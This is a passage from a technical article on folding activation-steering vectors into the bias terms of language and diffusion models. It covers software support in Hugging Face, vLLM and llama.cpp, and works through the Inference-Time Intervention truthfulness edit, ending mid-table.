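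Adding the bias to `o_proj` avoids the experts, but it exactly reproduces steering only for a vector added between attention and the experts. Moving a vector there from the end of the layer also shifts the router's input and may change which experts it picks, a side effect that doesn't exist in Llama. Chen and Yao tested how sensitive Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is to that choice, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Keeping the chosen experts but weighting them equally raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 50%, while picking eight experts at random made it nearly 18 times as high. A steering vector is unlikely to disturb the routing that much, but anyone using `o_proj` would do better to compute and test the vector between attention and the experts from the start.

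### Layers that run attention and the MLP in parallel

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two older open models from the research group EleutherAI, compute attention and the MLP side by side. Both sublayers read the stream as it enters the layer, and the layer adds both results at the end:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + (W_o z_{o,t} + b_o) + (W_d z_{d,t} + b_d).$$

Here $z_d$ doesn't depend on $b_o$, because the MLP doesn't take its own layer's attention output as input. Only the sum $b_o + b_d$ affects the stream, so putting $\alpha v$ in either bias, or half in each, gives the same model up to rounding. In Llama, putting $\alpha v$ in $b_o$ rather than $b_d$ also changes the MLP's output, because the shift is part of the MLP's input.

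A parallel layer therefore has no point between attention and the MLP at which to steer. A hook on the attention output has the same effect as a hook at the end of the layer. Both models already have a bias on the MLP output projection, so folding in the steering vector only requires adding $\alpha v$ to that bias.

### Edits to the embedding table

In Gemma 2, the output norms rule out the later biases. Adding the vector to every row of the embedding table still works, because the model doesn't normalise the embeddings before they enter the residual stream.

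Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by a constant, the square root of the residual stream's width. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a width of 3,584, so the constant is about 59.9. The edit to each row of the embedding matrix is therefore $\alpha v/59.9$. Without the division, the steering would be about 60 times too strong.

The larger Gemma 3 models accept images, which a separate vision encoder turns into a sequence of vectors for the language model. These vectors don't come from the embedding table, so editing the table doesn't change them, whereas a hook on the residual stream at every position would.

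Gemma 2 is also one of the models that reuse this table to score next tokens, an arrangement called tied embeddings. If $n$ is the normalised stream at the end of the model and $E_j$ is the row for token $j$, the edit changes the score from $E_j \cdot n$ to

$$\left(E_j + \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda}\right)\cdot n = E_j\cdot n + \frac{\alpha v\cdot n}{\lambda},$$

with $\lambda = 59.9$. The extra term is the same for every token $j$ and would normally cancel, but Gemma 2 first squeezes each score $x$ into the range from −30 to 30 with the function $30\tanh(x/30)$. This compresses large scores more than small ones, so adding the same number to all of them changes the gaps between them. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes the same observation about capped scores in general.

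The size of the effect depends on how close the scores are to the cap, and in Gemma 2 they can be well past it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined tasks in which the model chooses between two labels. At the midpoint between the two internal states it compared, the median size of the labels' raw scores was 42, or 1.4 times the cap. Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 42 and 38. After the cap the scores are 26.6 and 25.6, so the first token is about 2.6 times as likely as the second. If the edit adds 10 to both raw scores, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Without a cap, the ratio would be about 55 with or without the edit.

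The capping function is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores. The extra term can therefore affect the text only when the software samples from the probabilities instead of always picking the most likely token.

Storing two tables, an edited one for the input and the original for the scores, removes the effect. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the second table adds about 918 million parameters just to store a vector of 3,584 numbers. Models that already have separate tables don't have this problem. Beam, for example, also caps its scores at 30, but editing its input table doesn't change its output table. Gemma 3 dropped the cap, so the extra term cancels.

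### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers generate images and video. They start from random noise and remove it over a series of sampling steps, running the same network at every step. Many of them run it twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. If the two predictions are $y_c$ and $y_\varnothing$, the sampler uses

$$y_\varnothing + w\,(y_c - y_\varnothing),$$

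where the guidance scale $w$ exaggerates the influence of the prompt.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a set of constant vectors could reproduce. The study used eight public models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. For each one, the researchers froze the original model and trained vectors at the ends of its blocks to match the improved model's predictions, without using the reward. Every token and prompt received the same vectors. The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models.

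In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the image models, this took 288,768 parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging the differences between the two models' activations, which is closer to the usual way to make a steering vector, worked less well and recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain on the image models.

Like a bias, each of these vectors is constant across tokens and prompts. But most of the models use one vector for the pass with the prompt and another for the pass with the empty prompt, and all of them switch vectors partway through the sampling steps. The network's parameters stay the same throughout, so one fixed bias can't supply all of these vectors.

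The researchers also tested simpler arrangements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with one training run each. They scored the results with PickScore, which predicts which images people will prefer.

| Vectors at each block | Gain in PickScore |
|---|---|
| One set for all passes and steps | +1.30 |
| Separate sets for early and late steps | +1.33 |
| Separate sets for the two passes | +1.46 |
| Separate sets for both passes and steps | +1.47 |
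| Model trained with reinforcement learning | +1.61 |

A single set of vectors still gives about 81% of the full gain. Giving each sampling step its own set adds little, but giving each pass its own set adds much more. This is because the guidance formula, at the scale of 4.5 used here, multiplies a change in the first prediction by 4.5 and a change in the second by −3.5. If a shared vector shifts both predictions equally, most of the effect cancels. Separate vectors let training control the two changes independently.

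Even the single set of steering vectors couldn't be folded into the existing biases of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because the model multiplies each sublayer's output by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. The gate is computed from the noise level and the prompt. It would also multiply a bias on the output projection, so the bias's strength would change between sampling steps and between prompts.

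## How is a bias added to a model that has none, such as Llama?

Llama-style models omit biases because they work well without them. Raschka adds that biases can complicate code that fuses several operations into one, but rejects the idea that RMSNorm or the residual connection makes biases redundant. The standard software still supports biases, so adding one means changing a setting and writing a few lines of code.

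### The procedure in Hugging Face's Llama class

Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documents the Llama class in the Transformers library and lists two settings that add biases, both off by default. `attention_bias` creates biases on the query, key, value and output projections, and `mlp_bias` creates them on `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. Each setting applies to every layer, so adding a single steering vector as a bias also creates many other biases that must stay at zero.

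The code below folds a vector `v` with strength `alpha` into the end of the fifteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
k = 14                                # fifteenth layer, counting from zero
shift = (alpha * v.float()).to(torch.bfloat16)

# 1. Turn on the biases and load the original weights
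config = AutoConfig.from_pretrained(name)
config.mlp_bias = True
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, config=config, dtype=torch.bfloat16)

with torch.no_grad():
    # 2. Set every new bias to zero
    for layer in model.model.layers:
        mlp = layer.mlp
        for proj in (mlp.gate_proj, mlp.up_proj, mlp.down_proj):
            proj.bias.zero_()
    # 3. Write the steering vector into one of them
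    model.model.layers[k].mlp.down_proj.bias.copy_(shift)

# 4. Save the model, its settings and its tokenizer
model.save_pretrained("llama-steered")
AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name).save_pretrained("llama-steered")
```

Step 1 triggers a warning that the original checkpoint lacks 96 tensors. These are the new biases, three for each of the 32 layers, so the warning is harmless. After step 4, anyone can load the folder `llama-steered` like any other Llama model, because its `config.json` contains `"mlp_bias": true`.

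A vector that belongs between attention and the MLP requires setting `attention_bias` instead. This adds biases to `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` and `o_proj` in `layer.self_attn`. All four need to be set to zero before the vector is written into the `o_proj` bias.

Hugging Face hosts an example of the attention version, `honest_llama3_70B_instruct`, which stores a truthfulness edit in the `o_proj` biases. Its configuration sets `attention_bias` to true and `mlp_bias` to false, and specifies the standard class, `LlamaForCausalLM`. A file path in the configuration includes "top_48_heads". If the edit covers 48 heads, at least 32 of the model's 80 layers have an all-zero `o_proj` bias.

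An earlier model of the same kind, likenneth's *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, came with its own copy of the Llama code. Hugging Face labels such models "custom code", and users must allow that code to run before loading the model. The Llama 3 version avoids this by using the built-in setting.

### How many parameters this adds

The table shows the number of new parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has a stream width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, and eight sets of keys and values with 128 entries each.

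| Setting | New entries per layer | Total in 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| `attention_bias` | 4,096 (query) + 1,024 (key) + 1,024 (value) + 4,096 (output) = 10,240 | 327,680 |
| `mlp_bias` | 14,336 (gate) + 14,336 (up) + 4,096 (down) = 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

Enabling `mlp_bias` adds about 2 MB to the model's checkpoint of about 16 GB. Only 4,096 of the new numbers hold the steering vector, and the rest are zeros.

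### The wrong layer

Because of the off-by-one numbering described earlier, a vector made from `hidden_states[15]` belongs in the bias of `layers[14]`, the layer the code above edits.

In a 32-layer model, the last entry, `hidden_states[32]`, is an exception because the library records it after the final RMSNorm. A vector made from this entry has a different scale from the last layer's output, so using it as the bias of the last `down_proj` would not have the intended effect.

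A vector folded into the bias one layer too early or too late may still steer the model fairly well, so the mistake may not show in a few sample answers. Comparing the model's numerical outputs with those of the hooked model will reveal it.

### Biases that the software drops or never fills

A tempting shortcut is to leave the settings alone and attach a bias to one layer directly:

```python
mlp = model.model.layers[k].mlp
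mlp.down_proj.bias = torch.nn.Parameter(shift)
```

A bias added this way is lost when the model is saved and reloaded. `save_pretrained` writes the new tensor to disk, but `mlp_bias` is still false in the configuration, so the library rebuilds `down_proj` without a bias and discards the saved tensor with a warning.

Versions of Hugging Face's Llama code from before May 2024 will also load a checkpoint with a `down_proj` bias but run it without steering. They fix the MLP layers to have no biases, whatever the configuration contains. *add mlp bias for llama models* (Mishra, 2024) replaced the fixed value with the `mlp_bias` setting.

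vLLM can drop a bias without any warning. In one version of its Llama code, vLLM skips every tensor whose name ends in `.bias` if the layer was built without one. A comment gives the reason: checkpoints in GPTQ, a format for quantized models, sometimes contain extra biases. In a copy from July 2026, vLLM still does this for the layer that combines queries, keys and values. If the configuration lacks the right setting, the result can be an ordinary unsteered model and no error message.

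The opposite mistake is to turn on a setting without supplying all the biases. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes loading as creating a model with random weights and then replacing them with the pretrained ones. A bias that is missing from the checkpoint therefore keeps its initial value. Hugging Face's Llama class normally starts biases at zero, so step 2 is usually redundant. But PyTorch, the underlying library, starts them at random values, up to about 0.008 in either direction for a layer with 14,336 inputs. Explicitly setting the biases to zero avoids relying on library defaults.

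A missing bias could be worse in vLLM, which reserves memory for each bias without clearing it, so an unfilled bias contains whatever numbers were already there. By default, vLLM checks unquantized models for parameters missing from the checkpoint. However, the check exempts all parameters of unquantized linear layers, so a missing bias on `o_proj` or `down_proj` can apparently pass unnoticed.

`save_pretrained` prevents this by writing every bias to disk, including the zeros. The risk is highest for people who edit the checkpoint files by hand and add only the tensor they want.

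### Rounding and quantized weights

Most Llama checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Storing $\alpha v$ in this format changes each entry by at most about 0.4%. It's best to multiply $v$ by $\alpha$ at higher precision and round once at the end, as the code does.

Adding numbers of very different sizes causes larger errors. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. Suppose one entry of the stream is 100, the sublayer's update is 0.1 and the steering vector adds 0.2, so the exact sum is 100.3.

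- The hooked model first adds 0.1 to 100 and rounds the result back to 100. It then adds 0.2 and again rounds to 100.
- The folded model first adds 0.1 and 0.2 inside the linear layer, and then adds 0.3 to 100. It rounds that to 100.5.

Neither result is exact, but here the folded model is closer.

Quantization mainly affects the weight matrices, and their lower precision changes the model's computations whether or not it is steered. vLLM creates the bias separately from the quantized weights and keeps it in the model's ordinary number format, so the steering vector doesn't lose precision. The simplest order is to fold the vector into the full-precision model, test it, and then quantize. Methods that tune the quantization on sample text will then use the steered model's activations. Any later test should compare the folded model with a hooked model that has the same quantized matrices, because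 otherwise the test can't separate quantization error from a folding mistake.

### A model split across several devices

Large models often run on several GPUs at once. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix. For an output projection, GPU $i$ multiplies its slice $W_i$ by its part of the input, $z_i$, and the GPUs then add up their results. If each of $p$ GPUs also added the bias, the total would be

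$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}(W_i z_i + b) = Wz + p\,b.$$

If a layer is split across eight GPUs and each GPU adds the bias before their results are summed, the model would receive eight times the intended steering vector. vLLM avoids this by adding the bias on the first GPU only. It also raises an error if a split layer has a bias but doesn't sum the results itself. Custom inference code needs a similar safeguard. A hook must add the vector either after the results are summed or on only one GPU.

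### Support in vLLM and llama.cpp

Current vLLM code supports a third setting besides Hugging Face's two, `qkv_bias`. When `attention_bias` is true and `qkv_bias` is false, vLLM creates a bias on `o_proj` but not on the query, key and value projections. Hugging Face's Llama class has no `qkv_bias` setting and would still create all four biases, so a checkpoint meant for both programs should contain all four.

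llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, uses its own file format and needs no setting. llama.cpp's *llama : support attention bias on LLaMA architecture*, pull request 4283, added biases on the query, key, value and output projections. The program checks whether each bias is in the file and uses it if so. Scrivano and Roecker, in *llama : support small Granite models*, later added optional MLP biases in pull request 7481, because IBM's small Granite models use the Llama design with biases.

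| Software | Bias on `o_proj` | Bias on `down_proj` | What turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | Yes | Yes, since May 2024 | `attention_bias`, `mlp_bias` |
| vLLM | Yes | Yes | `attention_bias`, `mlp_bias` |
| llama.cpp | Yes, since pull request 4283 | Yes, since pull request 7481 | The tensor's presence in the file |

This covers the ordinary Llama architecture. Mixture-of-experts models need a copy of the bias on every expert, and support for them has to be checked separately.

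### Models with a bias on the values but not on `o_proj`

Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, has biases on the queries, keys and values, but none on `o_proj` or in the MLP. Its standard code has no setting for adding the missing biases. The value bias can partly make up for their absence.

As shown earlier, a constant added to every value reaches the stream through $W_o$, but heads that share a set of values also share its bias. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, Hugging Face's Llama code copies each of the eight sets for the four heads that use it. Let $G_j$ be the heads that share set $j$, and $c_j$ the 128 numbers added to that set's bias. The stream then shifts by

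$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}\Big(\sum_{k\in G_j} W_o^{(k)}\Big)\,c_j = Mc,$$

where $c$ stacks all the $c_j$ into one vector of 1,024 entries, and $M$ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. The shift therefore stays within a space of at most 1,024 dimensions, and it can't target a single head, since the other three heads in the group receive the same $c_j$.

The best approximation to a steering vector is the $c$ that minimizes the length of $Mc - \alpha v$. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584 and 28 heads sharing four sets of values, the calculation is short:

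```python
attn = model.model.layers[k].self_attn
W = attn.o_proj.weight.detach().float()      # 3584 x 3584
M = W.view(3584, 4, 7, 128).sum(dim=2).reshape(3584, 512)
c = torch.linalg.lstsq(M, shift.float()[:, None]).solution[:, 0]
with torch.no_grad():
    attn.v_proj.bias += c.to(attn.v_proj.bias.dtype)
```

The last line adds to the existing bias. Overwriting it would delete values that the model learned in training.

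This approximation would be poor for a vector in a random direction. The best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the target in Llama 3 8B, and about 0.38 in Qwen2.5-7B, where only 512 dimensions are available. Steering vectors aren't random, so the match could be better or worse, and it's worth comparing $Mc$ with $\alpha v$ before relying on the approximation. In a model where every head has its own values, such as Llama 2 7B, $M$ is the square matrix $W_o$, so the value bias can produce any vector if $W_o$ is invertible.

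A better option for Qwen2.5 may be to load it as a Llama model. The two have essentially the same design apart from Qwen's biases. With `attention_bias` turned on, Hugging Face's Llama class has room for Qwen's trained biases and a new one on `o_proj`, and turning on `mlp_bias` makes room for one on `down_proj`. People were converting earlier Qwen models this way in 2023, and according to llama.cpp's pull request, its attention biases work for "LLaMAfied Qwen models". Before adding any steering, one should check that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original.

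### Models whose attention weights don't sum to one

The value-bias method fails in gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Each head in these models has a learned number $s$, often called a sink, that takes part in the softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights. If $a_{tj}$ is the score between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $j$, the weight is

$$w_{tj} = \frac{e^{a_{tj}}}{e^{s} + \sum_i e^{a_{ti}}}.$$

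The sink takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so the remaining weights $w_{tj}$ sum to less than one. Adding $c$ to every value shifts the head's output at token $t$ by $c\sum_j w_{tj}$. If the sink takes 30% of the attention at one token and 80% at another, the shifts are $0.7c$ and $0.2c$. A constant bias on the values therefore can't produce the same nonzero shift at every token.

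The gpt-oss models already have a bias on `o_proj`. It is added after the softmax, in full, at every token, so adding $\alpha v$ to it reproduces the steering exactly.

Llama has no learned sinks, so each head's attention weights over the tokens sum to one. A head may still give much of its attention to the first token, but that token's value also includes the bias. A value bias is still slightly less precise than one on `o_proj`, because Hugging Face's code computes the attention weights in 32-bit precision and then rounds them to the model's own format.

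### Testing the folded model

The best test is to compare the edited model's logits, its scores for each possible next token, with those of the original model with an all-position hook. The code below continues the example and loads the models one at a time in float32, which has about seven significant digits and takes about 32 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model.

```python
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
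ids = tokenizer("The capital of France is",
                return_tensors="pt").input_ids

def add_shift(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):     # older library versions
        return (output[0] + shift.float(),) + output[1:]
    return output + shift.float()

def logits(path, hook=None):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        path, dtype=torch.float32)
    if hook is not None:
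        model.model.layers[k].register_forward_hook(hook)
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(ids).logits

plain = logits(name)
hooked = logits(name, add_shift)
folded = logits("llama-steered")

print((folded - hooked).abs().max())  # rounding error only
print((folded - plain).abs().max())   # should be far larger
```

The first difference should be tiny. The second checks that the steering has an effect, because with a very weak vector, the first difference could be tiny even if the model had lost its bias. The hook adds `shift`, the same rounded vector that the bias contains, so rounding it doesn't contribute to the first difference.

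The hook should go where the original experiment put it, which here is the end of the layer. A hook on `down_proj` of the same layer would confirm that the bias was saved correctly but not that the vector was in the right layer. The test should also use the saved and reloaded model, because the copy in memory still has its bias even if the next load will drop it.

In bfloat16, the differences will be larger. Logits between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125, so differences of 0.125 or more are normal. To judge whether a difference is just rounding, one can run the hooked model with two attention implementations, such as the library's "eager" and "sdpa", and see how much its logits change. Comparing generated texts is less reliable, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

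A final test should use the software that will run the model, since each program has its own rules for loading biases. In vLLM's code, the Llama layer returns two tensors, the MLP's latest update and the rest of the stream, which the next layer adds together. A hook must add the vector to only one of them, or the vector will be added twice. Results in vLLM can also depend on which other requests it processes at the same time. The `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` setting switches vLLM's linear layers to a version meant to prevent this, which makes small differences easier to interpret.

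## What happened when a truthfulness edit was stored in Llama's biases?

The best-documented case of folding began in 2023 with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues used to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They tested ITI with hooks and then released a Llama 2 model with the edit stored in its `o_proj` biases. More such models followed in 2024. All of these models have long been superseded, but the case is still useful because the stored edit changed tokens that the hooks had apparently not changed.

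### How the method chooses its heads

ITI starts from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Each question has several true and false reference answers, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs. The researchers ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the head's 128 output values to predict whether the answer is true.

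Many probes did no better than guessing. The best one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate on pairs left out of its training. ITI edits only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The model scored 42.3% for true and informative answers when the researchers steered those heads, and 35.4% when they steered every head.

The probes serve only to rank the heads. The direction of the edit, $\theta_k$ for head $k$, is the difference of means between true and false answers, scaled to length one. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the head's outputs along this direction. ITI then replaces the output $z_o^{(k)}$ with

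$$z_o^{(k)} + \alpha\,\sigma_k\,\theta_k.$$

The factor $\sigma_k$ scales the shift to the spread of each head's outputs along $\theta_k$. With $\alpha = 15$, the edit shifts a head's output by 1.5 if the standard deviation along $\theta_k$ is 0.1, and by 3 if it is 0.2. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is large, but it applies along only one direction in each head.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values on 81 of the questions. As the edit got stronger, the score rose and then fell. A strongly steered model often replies "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not as informative.

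### From 48 heads to one bias per layer

With $W_o^{(k)}$ again as head $k$'s block of the output projection, and $S$ as the set of selected heads in a layer, the edited attention update is

$$\sum_k W_o^{(k)} z_o^{(k)} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{k\in S} \sigma_k\, W_o^{(k)}\theta_k.$$

The second sum is the same at every token, so it can serve as the layer's bias:

$$b_o = \alpha \sum_{k\in S} \sigma_k\, W_o^{(k)}\theta_k.$$

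Li and colleagues give this formula for storing the edit. If a layer has three selected heads, the formula combines their three shifts, each of 128 numbers, into one vector of 4,096 numbers.

The edit's overall strength stays adjustable after folding. For instance, multiplying every stored bias by 10/15 turns an edit with $\alpha = 15$ into one with $\alpha = 10$.

### The results with the hook

Li and colleagues tested the hook on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. They used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to assess whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

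| Model | True and informative | True | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

For LLaMA-7B, the researchers used only 5% of the questions to find the edit and averaged three runs. For the other two models, they found the directions on one half of the questions, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. LLaMA-7B scored 42.3% when tested this way, so the extra questions probably don't explain why Alpaca gained so much more.

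Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score more than ITI did, to 49.5%, without editing the model. Combining the two raised it to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on the same 5% of the questions reached 36.1%.

The last two columns show the edit's side effects. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, and KL divergence measures how far the edit moves its next-token probabilities. LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy rose by 0.32, equivalent to a perplexity increase of about 38%. Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled. Vicuna's answers also became less informative, with its informative score (the combined score divided by the truthful score) falling from about 93% to 84%.

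The judge models add some uncertainty. Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers by hand and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. A reader who had skimmed the answers guessed, in a comment on their online announcement, that 10–20% of the judgments were wrong. The reader also thought that much of the gain came from a more cautious style, which a good prompt might also produce.

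There is some evidence that the edit does more than fit TruthfulQA. With the same directions and strength, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 89.6% to 91.1%.

These results all come from the hook, not from a model with stored biases. The cross-entropy and KL figures might carry over to a stored-bias version, because web text has no prompt for a hook to skip. They would carry over exactly if the researchers edited every token. The TruthfulQA scores are less likely to carry over, since every question comes in a prompt.

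### The models with stored biases

In July 2023, first author Kenneth Li released `honest_llama2_chat_7B`, the first model with ITI in its biases, from his account, likenneth. It is a version of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which is not in the table. The release included a sample question (whether a swallowed cherry seed will grow into a tree in the stomach) but no benchmark scores. Li had no GPU large enough to edit the bigger Llama 2 models, so he published the code for others to do it.

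In August 2024, Justin Ji announced a replication of ITI on a range of LLaMA models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, in *honest_llama*, likenneth's code repository for ITI. Ji uploaded the models with the edit stored in their biases to Hugging Face and put the replication's results in `iti_replication_results.md`.

The closest match to the original experiment is *honest_llama_7B*, from Ji's account, jujipotle. It stores the edit in the first-generation LLaMA-7B, with the same 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$ as Li and colleagues. Its description says that the edit improves truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA, but gives no figures.

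Ji warns in the announcement that the stored-bias models can't be compared exactly one-to-one with hooked ones "due to slight differences in when the activations are edited." To match the original method more closely, Ji suggests applying the biases only to tokens after the prompt, which an ordinary bias can't do.

Another difference is that two-fold testing produces two sets of directions, while a checkpoint can hold only one set of biases. Each set of directions comes from one half of the questions and is tested only on questions that weren't used to make it. If the checkpoint's biases come from all 817 questions, its TruthfulQA score no longer shows how well the edit works on new questions. Comparing that score with the 65.1% for Alpaca, for example, would be unfair to the hook, even if both versions edited the same tokens.

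The repository's test script can set the hook's strength to zero when running a model that already has the edit stored in its biases, so the edit isn't applied twice.

### Which tokens the hook edited

The formula for ITI has no index for token position, so it doesn't specify which tokens the hook edited. Li and colleagues illustrate the edit on the last token of the sequence and write that they repeat it for each next-token prediction. On the most natural reading, the hook edits the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of the answer, then edits each generated token and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

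Ji's warning supports this reading, except perhaps for the last prompt token, which "after the input prompt" would normally exclude. But another reader wrote in a summary of the paper under the announcement that the researchers add the vector "at every sequence position", which would make the hook identical to a stored bias. Ji's account deserves more weight because Ji had replicated the method with the project's code and was explaining a difference between two versions of the method.

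A later implementation also does not steer the prompt. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a worked example for the company's steering software, describes the method as adding the shift at every generated token. The software can steer all tokens, as a stored bias would, but the example uses only the "after_prompt" setting.

IBM tested LLaMA-7B with 48 edited heads and $\alpha = 15$ on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The share of questions on which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability rose from 27.5% to 34.0%. This is weak evidence that the edit generalises, because the directions came from 797 of the 817 test questions. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 38 categories and fell in 12. It rose from 27% to 73% on questions about superstitions, but fell from 47% to 7% on questions that invite confusion between places.

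### Taking the biases back out

In January 2024, zhengxuanzenwu turned the stored edit back into a hook. The resulting *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* contains the biases from Li's Llama 2 model in a form that pyvene, a library for changing activations, can add to the ordinary Llama 2 chat model. The conversion was easy because the original model has no `o_proj` biases, so the edited model's `o_proj` biases are the steering vector.

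The edit takes up about 0.14 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model. The files that zhengxuanzenwu published edit 14 of the model's 32 layers (6, 9 to 16, 21, 26, 27, 30 and 31, counting from zero). They hold one vector for each of those layers, or 57,344 numbers in total.

According to the repository, the pyvene version edits every decoding step but not the prompt, so it differs from the stored biases and, on the reading above, slightly from the original hook.

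| Version | Earlier prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hook, as Li and colleagues illustrate it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored biases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| pyvene version | No | No | Yes |

The last prompt token matters because the model uses it to choose the first token of the answer. If the edit starts only with the generated tokens, that first token is the same as without steering. In IBM's example, the unsteered LLaMA-7B answered "No" when asked whether every cat is a cat. Steering that starts after the prompt, however strong, can change only what follows this "No". The original hook and the stored biases can both change the first word.

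The pyvene version also allows a cleaner experiment, because it uses the same vectors as Li's stored-bias model on the same underlying Llama 2 model. Running both on the same questions would measure the effect of also steering the prompt, with the same heads, directions and strength.

zhengxuanzenwu reports that the conversion makes generation take about 1.8 times as long as usual, with almost no extra memory, but doesn't specify the hardware or the length of the texts. The additions take almost no time, so the slowdown probably comes from the extra code that pyvene runs around each edited layer. A simpler hook might be much faster, but a stored bias avoids this overhead entirely.

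Since September 2024, the repository's main scripts have also used pyvene for the hook. Its maintainers keep the older code in a separate folder and recommend it for replicating the 2023 paper, although they say the two approaches give similar results.

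## What changes when the edit also reaches the prompt and the system message?

The mismatch that Ji warned about in the Honest LLaMA models arises whenever someone tests a steering vector on the response alone and then folds it into a bias term. The bias also applies to the prompt, so the folded model builds a different KV cache from the same prompt.

Suppose we fold the scaled steering vector $\alpha v$ into the `down_proj` bias of layer 15 in a 32-layer Llama model. With a response-only hook, prefill runs as in the original model, so the cache holds the original keys and values for the whole prompt. In the folded model, layer 15 also adds $\alpha v$ at every prompt token. The prompt's keys and values in layers 1 to 15 stay the same, because the model computes them before the edit takes effect. In layers 16 to 32 they all change, and every response token attends to them.

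### The effect in a simplified attention head

Let $x_j$ be the normalised copy of the stream from which a head computes the key and value of token $j$. Assume for now that steering adds the same vector $s$ to every $x_j$, and that the head ignores the tokens' positions. The query at token $t$ then changes from $q_t$ to $q_t + \delta$, each key from $k_j$ to $k_j + \kappa$, and each value from $u_j$ to $u_j + c$. The shifts $\delta = W_q s$, $\kappa = W_k s$ and $c = W_v s$ are the same for all tokens. If the head has width $d_h$, the score between tokens $t$ and $j$ becomes

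$$\frac{(q_t+\delta)\cdot(k_j+\kappa)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{(q_t+\delta)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + m_t, \qquad m_t = \frac{(q_t+\delta)\cdot\kappa}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The extra term $m_t$ doesn't depend on $j$, so it adds the same number to every score. Writing $a_{tj}$ for the rest of the score, the attention weight is

$$w_{tj} = \frac{e^{a_{tj}+m_t}}{\sum_i e^{a_{ti}+m_t}} = \frac{e^{a_{tj}}}{\sum_i e^{a_{ti}}}.$$

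The shift of the keys cancels completely. As shown earlier, the shift of the values passes through, so the head's output moves by exactly $c$ regardless of prompt length.

The query's shift $\delta$ doesn't cancel either, because it adds $\delta\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ to each score, and this amount differs from key to key. A response-only hook also shifts the queries of response tokens, so both methods share this part of the effect.

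Under response-only steering, the prompt keeps its original keys while the response tokens have shifted ones. The number $m_t$ now goes only to the scores of response tokens and no longer cancels. If the prompt would otherwise receive a share $p$ of the attention, it receives

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{m_t}}.$$

A positive $m_t$ shifts attention away from the prompt, and a negative one shifts it towards the prompt. The head's output also gains only part of $c$, in proportion to the attention on response tokens. That part is usually small at the start of an answer and can grow as the answer gets longer.

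In a small example, a head attends to two prompt tokens, one earlier response token and the current token. Each value is a single number, the scores already include the query's shift, and $m_t$ and $c$ are both 1.

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Earlier response token | Current token | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
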